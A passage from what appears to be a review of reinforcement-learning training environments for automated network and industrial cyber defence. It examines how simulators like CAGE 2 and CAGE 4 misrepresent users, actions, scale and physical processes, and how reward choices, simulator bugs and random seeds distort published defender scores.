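Simulators can also show a defender less than a human operator would see, as Hicks and colleagues point out. An analyst might recognise a backup job from its account name and the time it runs. A defender that receives four bits per host may be unable to distinguish the backup from an intruder, in which case it can only learn to tolerate both or disrupt both.

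### Users

The simulated user in CAGE 2 causes false alerts but has no work that the defender could interrupt. The only penalty for disruption is a fixed one point for using Restore, so a policy can learn to wipe a workstation regardless of the time of day. CAGE 4 penalises failed work, but its users pick their tasks at random, so there is no working day or payroll deadline for the defender to learn.

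Du and Kiekintveld used more elaborate scripts on their eight-machine network. The scripts browse websites, run administration sessions of 20 to 30 seconds and transfer files for up to a minute. In one setting, users work in long bursts, and their activity overlaps with the attacker's in the alerts. When the defender isolates or reboots a host, users' failed attempts to reach it also raise alerts. A policy that isolates whatever raises alerts could therefore respond to the effects of its last decision as if they were a spreading attack.

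In one experiment, the defender's internal model of the network had one component for changes the defender caused and another for user activity. Merging the two increased the average loss per episode from 48 to 62 points against a cautious attacker, and from 38 to 48 against a bolder one.

Real employees also react to being locked out. They may phone the help desk, borrow a colleague's login or continue on a personal laptop. These reactions can undo a containment measure or create a new risk, but in CAGE 4 a user's failed task only lowers the defender's score. A policy trained with such users can learn to act as if isolation always contains the problem.

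### Actions

The Restore action takes one step in CAGE 2 and five in CAGE 4, where the rules list no chance of failure. Rebuilding a real server can mean finding a backup from before the intrusion, reinstalling software, changing passwords and checking that other systems can still connect. Any of these tasks can go wrong, and the backup may contain the intruder's tools. A policy trained only in simulation can learn to use Restore whenever it is unsure whether a machine is compromised, because the simulation leaves out these difficulties.

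Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, tried to bring the choices in CAGE 2 closer to an operator's. They added three actions:

- Patch makes attacks on a host less likely to succeed. Each host has a patch score between 0 and 1, which is the probability that an attempt to break in or gain higher privileges will fail. The score starts at 0. Each use of Patch adds 0.3, and each such attempt by the attacker subtracts 0.35.
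- Isolate cuts a host off from every other host. It costs 0.2 points for a user machine, 0.4 for an enterprise machine and 0.5 for an operational one.
- Unisolate reconnects the host. An intruder who was on it before is still there, unless the defender has used Remove or Restore.

The researchers also removed the decoy actions, because they thought decoys should be permanently installed rather than deployed by the defender during play, and Monitor, because it runs automatically after every step. That left six kinds of action: the three new ones plus Analyse, Remove and Restore. To help the defender learn, they added each host's patch score and isolation status to the observation and rescaled the reward to between −2.5 and 2.5.

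They then trained defenders with two standard algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and deep Q-networks (DQN), trying 162 combinations of settings for PPO and 486 for DQN. Each combination had five runs of 150 episodes. Over the last ten episodes, the best PPO combination averaged −48.5 points and the best DQN combination −107.7. After tuning PPO further, the researchers trained it ten times in the original gym and ten times in the modified one, and judged the resulting policies about equally good.

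This is evidence that the new actions do not prevent learning, but it is weak evidence about anything else, because the observation, the reward and the decoys changed along with the actions, and every test took place in the simulator. The new actions are also abstractions. A real patch permanently closes a particular flaw, although installing it may break an application. In this gym, a patch wears off after one attack, a rule meant to represent the attacker's reconnaissance and to stop the defender from overusing Patch. A policy can learn to protect a host by patching it repeatedly. It might also learn to leave the operational server isolated. The factory loses the server whether the defender isolates it or an attacker disrupts it, but the penalty for isolation is far smaller than the 10 points that CAGE 2 deducts for disruption.

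### Business cost

A reward has to combine lost sales, stolen data and idle staff into a single number. Bates and colleagues' experiments in MiniCAGE illustrate how much the weighting of these harms matters. The experiments compared the standard CAGE 2 reward with a simpler one that gave a point only when no hosts were compromised and the attacker was still in the user subnet.

Against defenders trained on the simpler reward, the attacker disrupted the operational server an average of 0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03 for the standard reward, but gained administrator rights on enterprise machines only 1.31 times, compared with 21.80. A factory that loses a day's production with every stoppage might prefer defenders trained on the standard reward, while a company worried about stolen records might prefer those trained on the simpler one. The simpler reward led to slightly fewer compromised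 hosts on average but more in the worst 5% of cases, so the choice also depends on how well an organisation can tolerate occasional severe attacks.

Adding up penalties host by host also ignores redundancy. Suppose two servers run the same service and either can handle the full load. Isolating one barely affects the business, but isolating both stops the service. If each isolation carries a 0.4-point penalty, the policy is trained to treat the second as no worse than the first. CAGE 4 avoids part of this problem by penalising users' failed work instead, but someone still had to choose the size of each penalty.

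### Scale

CAGE 2 has 13 hosts. With the same design, a network of 1,000 hosts would need an observation of 4,000 numbers and a list of 11,002 actions. CAGE 4 reserves space for 16 hosts in each zone, so the defender would not be able to see a seventeenth.

The size of a network also affects how likely an alert is to be correct. In a hypothetical example, a detector catches 99% of compromised hosts and wrongly flags 1% of healthy ones, and exactly one host is compromised.

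| | 13 hosts | 1,000 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised hosts flagged, on average | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Healthy hosts flagged, on average | 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 | 999 × 0.01 = 9.99 |
| Share of flagged hosts that are compromised | 0.99 / 1.11 ≈ 89% | 0.99 / 10.98 ≈ 9% |

Restoring every flagged host works well on the small network, where it means restoring about one machine per check, usually a compromised one. On the large network, it means restoring about eleven machines per check, ten of them healthy.

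The best response to a single alert can also change. Suppose the defender loses one point for each step a server is compromised, ten steps remain, and Restore works at once but carries a one-point penalty. Before the penalty, restoring a flagged server saves 8.9 points on average on the small network but only 0.9 on the large one. On the large network, the defender should therefore leave the server alone or look for more evidence.

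The needless restores continue after the intruder has gone. If the detector checks every host at every step, 1,000 healthy hosts produce about ten false alerts per step. If each restore takes five steps, as in CAGE 4, about 48 hosts would be out of service at any moment, assuming that a host raises no alerts while being restored.

The difference comes from the share of hosts that are compromised. If an intruder held 77 of the 1,000 hosts, about 89% of the flags would again be correct. But an intrusion usually starts with one machine, and an automated defender is attractive mainly because it can act early.

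If the detector's errors were independent, waiting for a second alert would help. On the large network, a second alert on the same host would raise the chance of compromise from 9% to 91%. But real errors tend to repeat, because a backup job that causes one false alert will probably cause another. Training on 13 hosts also gives a policy little incentive to learn to wait.

### What emulation still misses

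Running real software removes some of these problems, but Du and Kiekintveld say that their network remains artificial in its scripted users, two scripted attackers and short list of vulnerabilities. The attackers' limits matter most when a defender meets a new opponent. All eight machines run the same version of Ubuntu on identical virtual hardware, and the researchers planted four kinds of weakness in them.

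Office networks accumulate weaknesses over years, such as forgotten accounts, machines that nobody dares to update and firewall exceptions for projects that ended long ago. An organisation can copy these into an emulation only if it knows about them. An emulation also usually lacks failing disks, old printers and factory machinery.

Virtual machines can differ from physical ones even when the software is identical. Crussell, Kroeger and colleagues (2019), in *Virtually the Same*, measured this at Sandia National Laboratories. One machine requested the same web page from another as often as it could for 90 seconds. The researchers ran the test on physical machines and on virtual machines with two different network drivers: e1000, which imitates a real network card, and virtio, which was written for speed on virtual machines. They repeated each experiment ten times. These are some of the averages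 on a network limited to one gigabit per second:

| Measurement | Physical | virtio | e1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per second, 500-byte page | 14,420 | 13,590 | 6,476 |
| Requests per second, 1 MB page | 112 | 113 | 113 |
| Packets per request, 1 MB page | 67.7 | 77.3 | 105.7 |
| Variation in network delay, 500-byte page (milliseconds) | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

With small pages, the virtio driver came close to the physical machines' speed but made network delays too regular, while the e1000 driver matched the delays but reached less than half the physical machines' speed. This was partly because a fault in e1000 froze connections for multiples of 13 seconds. A defender that checks its hosts every five seconds could mistake such a freeze for an attack or an outage. The e1000 driver was the default in Sandia's software, so experimenters often left it in place.

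The researchers concluded that virtual machines behaved reasonably like physical ones for this simple task. The physical tests ran on older servers than the virtual tests, so virtualisation may not explain every difference. The experiment involved no attacker or defender, so it provides little evidence about whether a defender would make the same decisions on virtual and physical machines.

Recording tools and shared servers also distort an emulated network's performance. In the later paper on more than 10,000 experiments, Crussell and his co-authors found that the tests ran 5% to 13% faster with the recording tools switched off. They also ran up to 80 pairs of virtual machines at once, and performance fell sooner than they had expected. With two or four pairs, each pair sometimes ran faster than a single pair did. When many virtual machines share a few servers, the network's delays may therefore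 depend on how researchers distribute the machines among those servers.

There seems to be no agreed measure of fidelity. Crussell and colleagues counted two averages as similar if they differed by no more than 10%, a threshold they called arbitrary. *Gotham Testbed* (2022), which describes an emulated network of internet-connected devices, uses a checklist instead. It covers each device's computing resources and software, the attacker's tools, the quality of the links and the layout of the network, but not ordinary users. Tarman, Rollins and colleagues describe how one research group repeated another's emulation experiment on a different testbed, and propose metrics for comparing the results. These approaches all compare testbeds or their output, and none directly measures whether a defender would choose the same action.

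### When an abstraction is harmless

Defenders of simple gyms can reply that a gym needs only enough detail for a policy to choose well. Hicks and colleagues accept a version of this and recommend starting with a small problem that preserves "the core decision-making structure and causal factors" of the real one. If Restore takes five minutes in the simulator and twenty on the network, the error does no harm as long as restoring remains the best choice.

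The argument can be made precise. Let h be what the defender has observed so far, and let Q(h, a) be the expected return on the real network if it takes action a and then continues as well as it can. If the gym teaches it to choose action g, the loss from the gym's simplifications in that situation is

L(h) = maxₐ Q(h, a) − Q(h, g).

A gym can be accurate in nearly every respect and still have a large loss. For example, a policy trained on 13 hosts might learn to restore a host on the first alert, then keep doing so on a network of 1,000. The loss can also be zero even if every delay and probability in the gym is wrong.

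When Emerson and colleagues simplified CAGE 2 into MiniCAGE, they partly tested whether the two simulators give the same results. They paired each of three fixed defenders with each of two attackers and ran each pair for 500 episodes in both simulators. The average scores agreed within the margin of error, with a correlation of 1.00. This is good evidence that MiniCAGE reproduces the overall results for those six pairs. However, the best action in a particular situation could still differ between the simulators, and the test did not include a real network.

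Another approach is to change one abstraction and check whether the conclusions still hold. Bates and colleagues did this with turn order. Two of their reward designs tied at 0.90 compromised nodes when the attacker always moved first. When the order varied, one averaged 4.50 and the other 6.91, a difference that testing only the fixed order would have missed.

A more direct test would use an emulator that can return to a saved state. Researchers could pause an attack when the policy has to choose an action, copy the network, try each plausible action from that state and compare the average outcomes with the simulator's ranking. On a network like Du and Kiekintveld's, trying five actions 20 times each, at eight minutes per run, would take 800 minutes on one copy of the network or 100 minutes on eight, plus the time for resets. That is practical for a few dozen important decisions, such as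 whether to isolate a database server after one alert, but not for every situation a policy might face. Researchers would also need to score the outcomes with a measure the organisation accepts, such as hours of lost service and records stolen, because using the gym's own reward would hide any mistake in it.

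## How well are industrial networks represented?

CAGE 2 simulates a network that supports a factory, but not the factory itself. An attack on the operational server lowers the defender's score but has no simulated physical effects, such as overheating or a spill. Gyms for industrial networks add the controllers and operator screens that run machinery, but most do not simulate the machinery. This omission is serious because an industrial defender can cause the damage it is supposed to prevent, for example by restarting a controller at the wrong moment.

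### From the office to the pumps

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. At the lowest level, sensors measure conditions such as the water level in a tank, and pumps and valves change those conditions. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a rugged computer that runs one short program over and over. On each pass, called a scan cycle, it reads the sensors, calculates a response and sets the pumps and valves. Operators follow the process and change settings on screens called human-machine interfaces. Engineers use a separate workstation to rewrite the PLCs' programs.

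*Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) arranges these machines in a common four-layer layout. Ordinary office computers form the enterprise network at the top. Below it are a supervisory network with the screens and the engineering workstation, a control network with the PLCs, and the physical process, which consists of two water tanks. The attacker starts from the enterprise network, breaks into a supervisory machine, learns how that machine commands the PLCs and then uses it to tamper with a tank.

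Mistakes in responding to such an intruder can cause physical damage, such as a flood, that can't be reversed the way a deleted file can be restored from a backup. Elicha and Lopez, in *Dispatching advanced and adaptive intrusion responses for IIoT-based systems*, note that industry has avoided automated responses because a misstep can disrupt critical processes. Familiar commands also have different effects on industrial equipment. A PLC that loses its network connection will usually go on controlling its pump, although the operators can no longer see what it is doing, while powering the PLC off leaves the pump uncontrolled.

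Much industrial equipment is old. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Operational Technology Cyber Security* (Wilson, Menzies and colleagues, 2024) calls operational technology "brittle" because of its legacy systems, outdated engineering assumptions and lack of modern security controls. Older devices may not have the capacity to re-authenticate often, and *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) warns that a defence that requires them to can starve a controller of resources, much as a denial-of-service attack would.

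The process also imposes deadlines and limits, even when there is no attack. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues modelled Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working plant used for security experiments. Its PLCs complete a scan cycle every 500 milliseconds, and a command that misses its cycle waits for the next one. The plant's alarm thresholds include a pH range of 6.75 to 7.25 and upper and lower levels for two tanks.

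The operator screens poll the PLCs at fixed intervals, so defenders can spot a new connection more easily than they could on an office network. But engineers also make changes at irregular times, and an intruder on the engineering workstation can send the same kinds of command.

### What a faithful gym would need

A hypothetical tank with 30 cm of headroom, whose level rises 2 cm a minute while its controller is off, overflows after 15 minutes. Restarting the controller takes 5 minutes and lets the water rise 10 cm, which is safe. Rebuilding the controller from a clean copy takes 20 minutes, so the tank overflows for the last five. A training environment may treat both as the same "restore" action, with one fixed penalty. Training there would not reward a policy for choosing the restart, or for closing the inlet before a rebuild.

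The right choice also depends on the water level. With only 8 cm of headroom, the tank overflows after 4 minutes and even the restart is unsafe, although the network, attacker and alerts are the same.

To capture this, a gym needs a model of the process coupled to its model of the network. For a tank, the process model can be as simple as

h(t + Δt) = h(t) + (q_in − q_out)Δt / A

where h is the water level, q_in and q_out are the flows in and out, A is the area of the tank's base and Δt is the time step. The coupling runs in both directions. The network model determines which pump and valve commands arrive, and when, and these set the flows. The new level then travels back over the network as a sensor reading, which the attacker may falsify.

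Simulated controllers also have to fail the way real ones do. The rate of 2 cm a minute assumes that the inlet valve stays open when the controller stops. If the valve closes by itself, the 20-minute rebuild is safe too.

Finally, the reward has to count physical harm. Le and Stadler's penalties show how easily a reward can omit it. Their defender loses 10 points for each 30-second step in which an attacker has corrupted a tank, 3 for resetting a tank's process and 2 for resetting a supervisory machine. Resetting all three supervisory machines and both processes at once loses 12 points, barely more than leaving one tank corrupted for 30 seconds. In a real plant, that reset could leave the operators unable to see or control either tank. The model also treats every reset as immediate, whereas a 20-minute rebuild would last 40 steps. Le and Stadler acknowledge that their work does not yet consider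 operational safety.

### Control networks without a process

Wilson and colleagues built IPMSRL, a simulator of the system that monitors and controls machinery on a ship. It covers the propulsion system, the chilled-water plants, and the consoles, PLCs and network switches connected to them. An attacker infects one component, advances through up to twelve stages of attack there and spreads to its neighbours. Two learned defenders can contain a component, eradicate the infection, return the component to operation, or wait. Containing a component takes it out of service.

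In IPMSRL, researchers can give each action a delay that depends on its type and on how far the infection has advanced, so the environment could distinguish a 5-minute restart from a 20-minute rebuild. It does not model the ship's motion or the temperature of its machinery, so it could not show which delay would endanger the ship, and losing propulsion counts the same in a narrow channel as in the open sea.

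The defenders win if they clear every infection and return every contained component to service within 50 steps. They lose as soon as an infection reaches critical machinery, and anything else is a draw. With a win worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, the results depended heavily on how often an infection raised an alert:

| Chance of an alert | Average outcome | Average length in steps |
|---|---|---|
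| 100% | 0.9995 | 3.3 |
| 75% | 0.977 | 5.8 |
| 50% | 0.791 | 23.0 |
| 0% | 0.496 | 50.0 |

Wilson and colleagues equate the 0.977 score with winning over 97.5% of episodes. Since draws count for half, the share of wins could be as low as 95.4%. Without alerts, the defenders could usually draw but almost never clear the network. Only an infection or an attempted infection triggers an alert in this simulator, so the experiment covers missed attacks but not false alerts. *Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency* (2024) tests ways to make defenders learn faster, including removing unsuitable actions from their options, but still uses IPMSRL.

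Other simulators make a similar compromise. *Autonomous Attack Mitigation for Industrial Control Systems* (2021) presents a learned defender that beat an automated playbook on a large simulated control network while taking less disruptive actions. *Hierarchical Adversarially-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2025) simulates eight subsystems, each with its own PLC, that exchange messages over Modbus, a common industrial protocol. Its local defenders can raise an alert, quarantine a subsystem, patch it or do nothing. They cannot put the equipment into a safe state before interfering with its controller.

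Emulation makes the control network more realistic. Le and Stadler emulated one in Docker containers, with open-source PLC software and real Modbus traffic. They attacked it for 14 days and recorded packet counts in 40,000 periods of 30 seconds. A simulator then used those counts to generate the defender's observations, and training took about an hour.

Measuring the traffic for every combination of network state and defensive action would have taken about 100 million periods. Le and Stadler had 40,000, so they assumed that the traffic depends only on what the attacker is doing. In their simulator, resetting a PLC has no direct effect on the packet counts, whereas a real PLC stops responding to the operators' screens while it restarts. A policy trained in the simulator might mistake that lack of response for part of the attack.

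The trained defenders then faced each of three scripted attackers on the emulated network in 20 episodes of 50 minutes. The best defender performed nearly as well as one that could see the true state of every machine. This is good evidence that packet counts can reveal an attacker's progress on that network. The defender's model describes each tank only as normal or corrupted, so the test provides no evidence about water levels.

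Iturbe and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in action*, trained their defenders directly on an emulated network rather than in a simulator. Nyberg and colleagues describe the network as four hosts and a digital measurement system, running on virtual machines, with MITRE's Caldera as the attacker. The defenders had 13 types of action, including disabling hosts, signing out users and deleting files. Defenders trained with PPO and with DQN both learned effective responses despite the variable delays of real software.

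The emulated network had no users besides the attacker, and Nyberg and colleagues found no mention of false alerts. The Greek electricity company Public Power Corporation took part in the study, but both training and testing took place on the emulated network. The actions that Nyberg and colleagues list would also suit an office network, and none of them operates a pump or a breaker.

### Adding the physics

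A few projects model the physical process. *AlphaSOC* (Silva, Hickert and colleagues) simulates a large ship's navigation controls together with the ship's physics, including its two rudders and its thrusters. Unlike IPMSRL, this kind of simulator can show a compromised rudder controller turning the ship off course.

For power grids, *An Emulation Anchored Digital Twin Testbed for Cyberattack and Defense Analysis* (2026) describes a learned defence with separate policies for normal operation and for critical scenarios such as cascading failures and cyberattacks. Separate policies make sense because disconnecting a line that the grid can normally spare may spread a blackout when other lines have already failed. The paper's own testbed represents a hospital. It keeps a human supervisor over the learned defender, on the grounds that full autonomy remains difficult where safety is at stake.

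Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues measured the effects of a defence that does not account for the physical process. Their defender, BALLAST, changes the network addresses of a water plant's machines every few minutes so that an intruder's map of the network goes out of date. Each change can delay or lose control messages. If that happens while a valve is moving, the valve may stay in the wrong position for a whole scan cycle.

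To prevent this, a neural network trained on five days of SWaT's records forecasts tank levels and pH. A safety check blocks any address change whose forecast comes too close to an alarm limit. BALLAST also keeps the old addresses working briefly after a change so that messages in transit can arrive.

The results labelled SWaT come from a simulation, not the physical plant. A simulator of the plant's hydraulics and chemistry exchanged messages with simulated controllers over an emulated network of seven hosts. The researchers ran each defence 50 times for 30 minutes and counted a violation whenever a tank level or the pH stayed outside its limits for two consecutive readings, one second apart. Tracking error measures how far the process deviated from its target.

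| Defence | Violations in 50 runs | Packets lost | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed addresses (no defence) | 0 | 0.00% | 0.042 |
| Address changes at random times | 18 | 15.30% | 1.850 |
| Earlier learned method, RL-MTD | 5 | 5.90% | 0.920 |
| BALLAST without the safety check | 8 | 7.20% | 1.250 |
| BALLAST with abrupt address changes | 0 | 11.30% | 0.055 |
| BALLAST | 0 | 0.08% | 0.048 |

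The abrupt version of BALLAST lost almost twice as many packets as RL-MTD, yet its tracking error was about 17 times smaller. Its packet losses occurred at moments that the safety check had already cleared. A gym that scored only network performance would wrongly rank RL-MTD above BALLAST.

BALLAST also cut the share of an intruder's probes that reached a live machine from 99.5% to 14.8%. But the intruder in these runs only scanned the network and never tampered with the plant, so there were no violations even without a defence. The experiment therefore measures any physical harm the defence causes, but not the physical harm it prevents. An attacker who already knows a controller's real address could still send it commands.

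Fifty runs are also too few to establish safety. Even with zero violations in 50 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 5.8% per run, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a plant that operates around the clock would average nearly three half-hour periods a day with a violation. The difference between BALLAST's zero violations and RL-MTD's five falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056).

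### Tests on physical equipment

No published study appears to have let a learned policy respond to attacks on a working industrial plant, but some trials have gone beyond simulated and emulated networks. The UK's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme, which also supported IPMSRL, tested a trained defender against a real attack on a rig with sensors, laptops, servers and a small robot. Elicha and Lopez tested a response service that combines expert rules with reinforcement learning, as a proof of concept on an experimental testbed. Le and Stadler plan to move to an industrial testbed with a company and add safety constraints.

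Tests on a small robot can reveal hardware problems such as lost messages and slow restarts, but they are weak evidence for giving a policy control over dangerous equipment. A small robot can usually stop where it is without harm, while a chemical reactor may need cooling for hours after the operators decide to shut it down.

### Does a stable network make the job easier?

Industrial networks are arguably easier to model than office networks. A plant may keep the same controllers at the same addresses for years. Nyberg and colleagues, who criticise other researchers for assuming a fixed network, accept that the assumption may be valid for certain industrial systems. The defenders used by Iturbe and colleagues take a fixed-length list of readings, which would be a handicap in an office where laptops come and go but might suit a small substation. Physical processes also obey known laws, so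 the change in a tank's water level can be calculated from its inflow and outflow, while no equation predicts when an office worker will open a file.

However, the physical process can change while the network stays the same. In the tank example, the safe choice changes within minutes as the level rises. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues also expect their neural network's forecasts to become less accurate over weeks as the plant's equipment wears out. They trained the neural network only on normal operation, as most plants would have to, but a defender has to make its most important decisions when the plant is behaving abnormally. Most industrial networks also now connect to office networks, which change more, and an intruder may enter through them.

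The case is therefore stronger for the network map than for the consequences of a response. A stable plant does let engineers check a gym against it without launching an attack, since they already restart and replace controllers during planned maintenance. If they recorded how long each job took and how far the levels, pressures and temperatures moved, they could compare those figures with the gym's predictions before training defenders in it. A gym that predicted a 5-minute restart would fail the check if the plant took 20 minutes.

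## What does a score in a gym measure?

Researchers compare learned defenders mainly by their average score over many simulated episodes. Even if the simulated network were perfectly realistic, this average could mislead for three reasons. The simulator may not behave as its published rules suggest, the average may come from too few runs to tell two defenders apart, or the reward may not match what the organisation wants. Programmers can fix the simulator and more runs can make the average more reliable, but neither corrects a poorly chosen reward.

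### How common the problems are

In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed papers that apply deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, to cybersecurity. They found 1,603 papers, kept the 363 that had appeared at leading venues or attracted more than ten citations a year, and narrowed these to the 66 that fitted their topic. Two reviewers independently checked each paper for 11 pitfalls and agreed on 81.5% of their judgements. Where the evidence was unclear, they chose the milder verdict. Every paper had at least two pitfalls, and the average was 5.8.

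These are the pitfalls that bear most on whether a score would carry over to a real network:

| Pitfall | Papers fully affected | Papers partly affected |
|---|---|---|
| Training not shown to have settled | 28 | 19 |
| Variation between training runs not analysed | 38 | 6 |
| Hidden information treated as visible | 20 | 20 |
| Changing conditions ignored | 23 | 13 |
| Environment too simple | 12 | 15 |
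| Task modelled incorrectly | 17 | 6 |
| Assumptions that a real deployment could not meet | 10 | 9 |

Only seven of the 66 papers concern autonomous cyber defence. The others cover areas such as intrusion detection, evasive malware and web security, so the table is a poor guide to how often gym studies go wrong. Researchers in web security can often test on live applications, for instance, while those who train network defenders rely on a handful of simulators. The review also left out systems with several learning agents, such as the teams of defenders built for CAGE 3 and CAGE 4.

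### Reproducing two published scores

Rice and colleagues audited CAGE 4 itself. They used KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two defenders whose code and trained policies are public. KEEP came fifth of 14 on the challenge leaderboard, and none of the four teams above it released a defender that others could run. H-MARL Expert, which divides the work among several sub-policies, appeared after the challenge closed.

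Over four runs of 100 episodes each, KEEP averaged −191.34, against a published score of −193.68, and H-MARL Expert averaged −131.34, against a published −129.53. Both published scores fall inside the 95% intervals, which are about 20 points wide, so the scores are reproducible at least within that margin. For most of their other comparisons, Rice and colleagues used a single run of each defender on the same 100 starting networks. In those runs, KEEP scored −187.32 and H-MARL Expert scored −136.43.

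### Orders that never run

Some actions in CAGE 4 take several steps. Trouble starts when one of the five defending agents gives a new order before its last action has finished:

1. An agent orders a Restore on one host. The action takes five steps, and the simulator marks the agent as busy.
2. On the next step, the agent orders a Restore on another host. The simulator finds an action already in progress and discards the new order. It neither queues the order nor reports an error.
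3. The simulator's record for that step shows "Sleep", as if the agent had chosen to do nothing.
4. The simulator still deducts one point for the second Restore, because it charges for the orders it receives and not for the actions it carries out.

An agent that repeated the same order on all five steps would lose five points for restoring one machine. Under the challenge's rules, agents should wait, and its maintainers say they intended the simulator to discard early orders. But the observation described in the rules does not include whether an agent is busy, and the penalty is not in the published reward tables.

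KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid the problem because each has extra code that checks whether an agent is busy. Rice and colleagues switched those checks off to measure what they were worth:

| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the check | −187.32 | −136.43 |
| Score without the check | −286.90 | −282.41 |
| Points lost | 99.58 | 145.98 |
| Discarded Restores per episode, without the check | 102.58 | 145.98 |

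H-MARL Expert's agents took exactly the same actions with and without the check in all 100 episodes. They defended the network equally well, but the check more than doubled their loss. Removing the check altered KEEP's random choices, which changed its actions somewhat, but the penalty still accounts for all of its lost score. Without the checks, the two defenders would be 4.49 points apart instead of 50.89.

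The fault matters most to people who add a component to a defender. The researchers gave KEEP an automatic supervisor that had access to the network's true state and ordered a Restore when it detected a compromised host. When the supervisor gave orders without checking whether agents were busy, it issued about 402 per episode, of which about 74 ran, and the score was −520.29. When it waited for each agent to be free, the score was −192.84. Again, the agents carried out identical actions in both cases.

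A less active version of the supervisor led the researchers to conclude wrongly that a hierarchical defender was harder to supervise. Against a more damaging attacker, that version's orders recovered 48.7% of the extra loss for KEEP but only 14.0% for H-MARL Expert, the hierarchical defender. Once the supervisor waited for free agents, its orders recovered 67.3% for KEEP and 58.7% for H-MARL Expert, with overlapping margins of error.

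At least one published defender gives orders to agents that are still busy. Castro and colleagues built it on a large language model and did not give the model the option of doing nothing. Rice and colleagues note that in 101 of the 499 decisions recorded in one episode, the model recognised that it was still deploying a decoy and ordered an analysis anyway.

This fault cannot occur in CAGE 2, where every action takes one step, but Emerson and colleagues found others there. The original code missed some break-ins, applied penalties inconsistently, treated a decoy file server as a decoy web server, and made another type of decoy impossible to remove. Some attacks also failed on hosts where they should have worked. A good score might therefore depend on a bug that protected those hosts.

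### Random choices in testing and training

A bug-free simulator can still give an unreliable average. In each situation, KEEP's policy assigns a probability to every action and uses those probabilities to pick one at random. CAGE 4's evaluation script fixes the random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices) for the network but not for the policy, so the same policy gets a different score each time somebody tests it.

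Rice and colleagues ran KEEP four times on each of the 100 starting networks. Differences between the networks produced a standard deviation of 21.03 points, while repeated runs on the same network varied by 59.39. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the share due to the policy's own random choices is

59.39² / (59.39² + 21.03²) = 3,527 / 3,969 ≈ 88.9%.

The 95% interval for this share runs from 71.6% to 99.8%. Without the five most variable episodes, the share falls to 72.0%. The random choices have a large effect because a single different action changes what the attacker and the simulated users do afterwards.

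KEEP's episode scores have a variance of 3,969, so an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. Two runs of the same KEEP policy differed by as much as 14.9 points, while first and second place on the CAGE 4 leaderboard are only 4.65 points apart. If those entries vary as much as KEEP does, each would need roughly 1,400 episodes, instead of the 100 that the challenge used, to distinguish a gap of that size from chance. The gap of about 50 points between KEEP and H-MARL Expert is too large to be explained by chance variation between runs.

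A score also depends on how the policy picks its actions. When KEEP always took its most probable action instead of choosing at random, its score fell from −187.32 to −552.22. Papers that report a score without the selection method therefore omit a choice that can almost triple the loss.

Chance in training also affects the score. The researchers trained KEEP from scratch three times, changing only the random seed. Each run lasted for the length suggested as useful in a comment in KEEP's code. The three policies averaged −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97. That spread of 126.7 points is more than five times the width of the interval for repeated tests of the published policy. One of the three matched the published policy, so the published score is attainable, but a team that repeated the training once could easily conclude that the method did not work. Two of the runs were still improving when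 they stopped, so part of the spread may reflect how fast each one learned.

KEEP's published training code has problems of its own. It starts every episode from the same network layout and learns from only five of every 25 episodes it generates. The released files do not show whether the published policy came from this code. The code also skips the steps during which an agent is still carrying out an action and credits their rewards to the agent's next decision, whereas the standard method credits them to the decision that started the action. In four pairs of training runs, the versions that did not skip those steps were ahead after 100 updates but behind from 200 onwards. These runs do not establish why, but they show that this choice, which most researchers inherit without noticing, can change which defender looks better.

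McFadden and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in MiniCAGE, the fast rewrite of CAGE 2. They trained defenders with four configurations of the same algorithm, 20 times each, for 2.5 million steps. By the end, two configurations had levelled off and the other two were still improving, so ranking all four at that point would compare finished policies with unfinished ones. Early in training, a lucky run with one of the slower configurations could also have made it look second best, although that configuration's average was lower.

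### What the points reward

The size of the penalty for Restores that do run is a value judgement. KEEP loses one point for each of its 77.46 Restores per episode, which adds up to 41.4% of its total loss. H-MARL Expert orders 37.20, which account for 27.3% of its loss. This difference accounts for 40.3 of the 50.89 points between the two. If both defenders behaved as they do now, a penalty of zero would shrink the gap to about 11 points and a penalty of two would widen it to about 91. CAGE 4 also deducts points when a Restore stops someone working, so the penalty arguably counts part of the disruption twice.

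Bates and colleagues identify similar problems in the reward for CAGE 2. Using Restore once loses the defender as many points as leaving an attacker in control of a user machine for ten steps. This encourages the defender to neglect user machines, even though the attacker has to go through them to reach anything more valuable. The reward also deducts the same amount for a compromised enterprise server as for the operational server, although an attacker on the operational server is much closer to stopping the factory.

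Defenders trained in MiniCAGE with the standard reward restored machines 85.58 times per episode, including 57.36 times on enterprise machines and 16.31 times on user machines. Defenders trained on the simpler reward, which gave points only for a clean network, restored machines only 66.33 times per episode, even though that reward did not penalise restoring. Of those restores, 62.93 were on user machines.

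Which defenders did better depends on the measure. Those trained on the simpler reward had slightly fewer compromised hosts, but that count gives an office workstation the same weight as the factory's operational server. On the standard CAGE 2 reward, they averaged −1.37 points per step, against −0.99 for defenders trained on the standard reward. Their median step was better, at −0.97 against −1.09, but they had more of the rare steps in which the operational server went down, which lowered their average.

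A defender can also get a perfect score while its network is repeatedly compromised. In one experiment in Yawning Titan, the defender earned a point for every step that ended with no node compromised, and the attacker always moved first. The trained defenders scored 100 out of 100. Over those 100 steps, the attacker took over a node about 90 times, and the defender restored a node every time it acted. No policy could have done better, since the attacks never failed, but on a real network a machine would have been in the middle of a rebuild throughout the episode.

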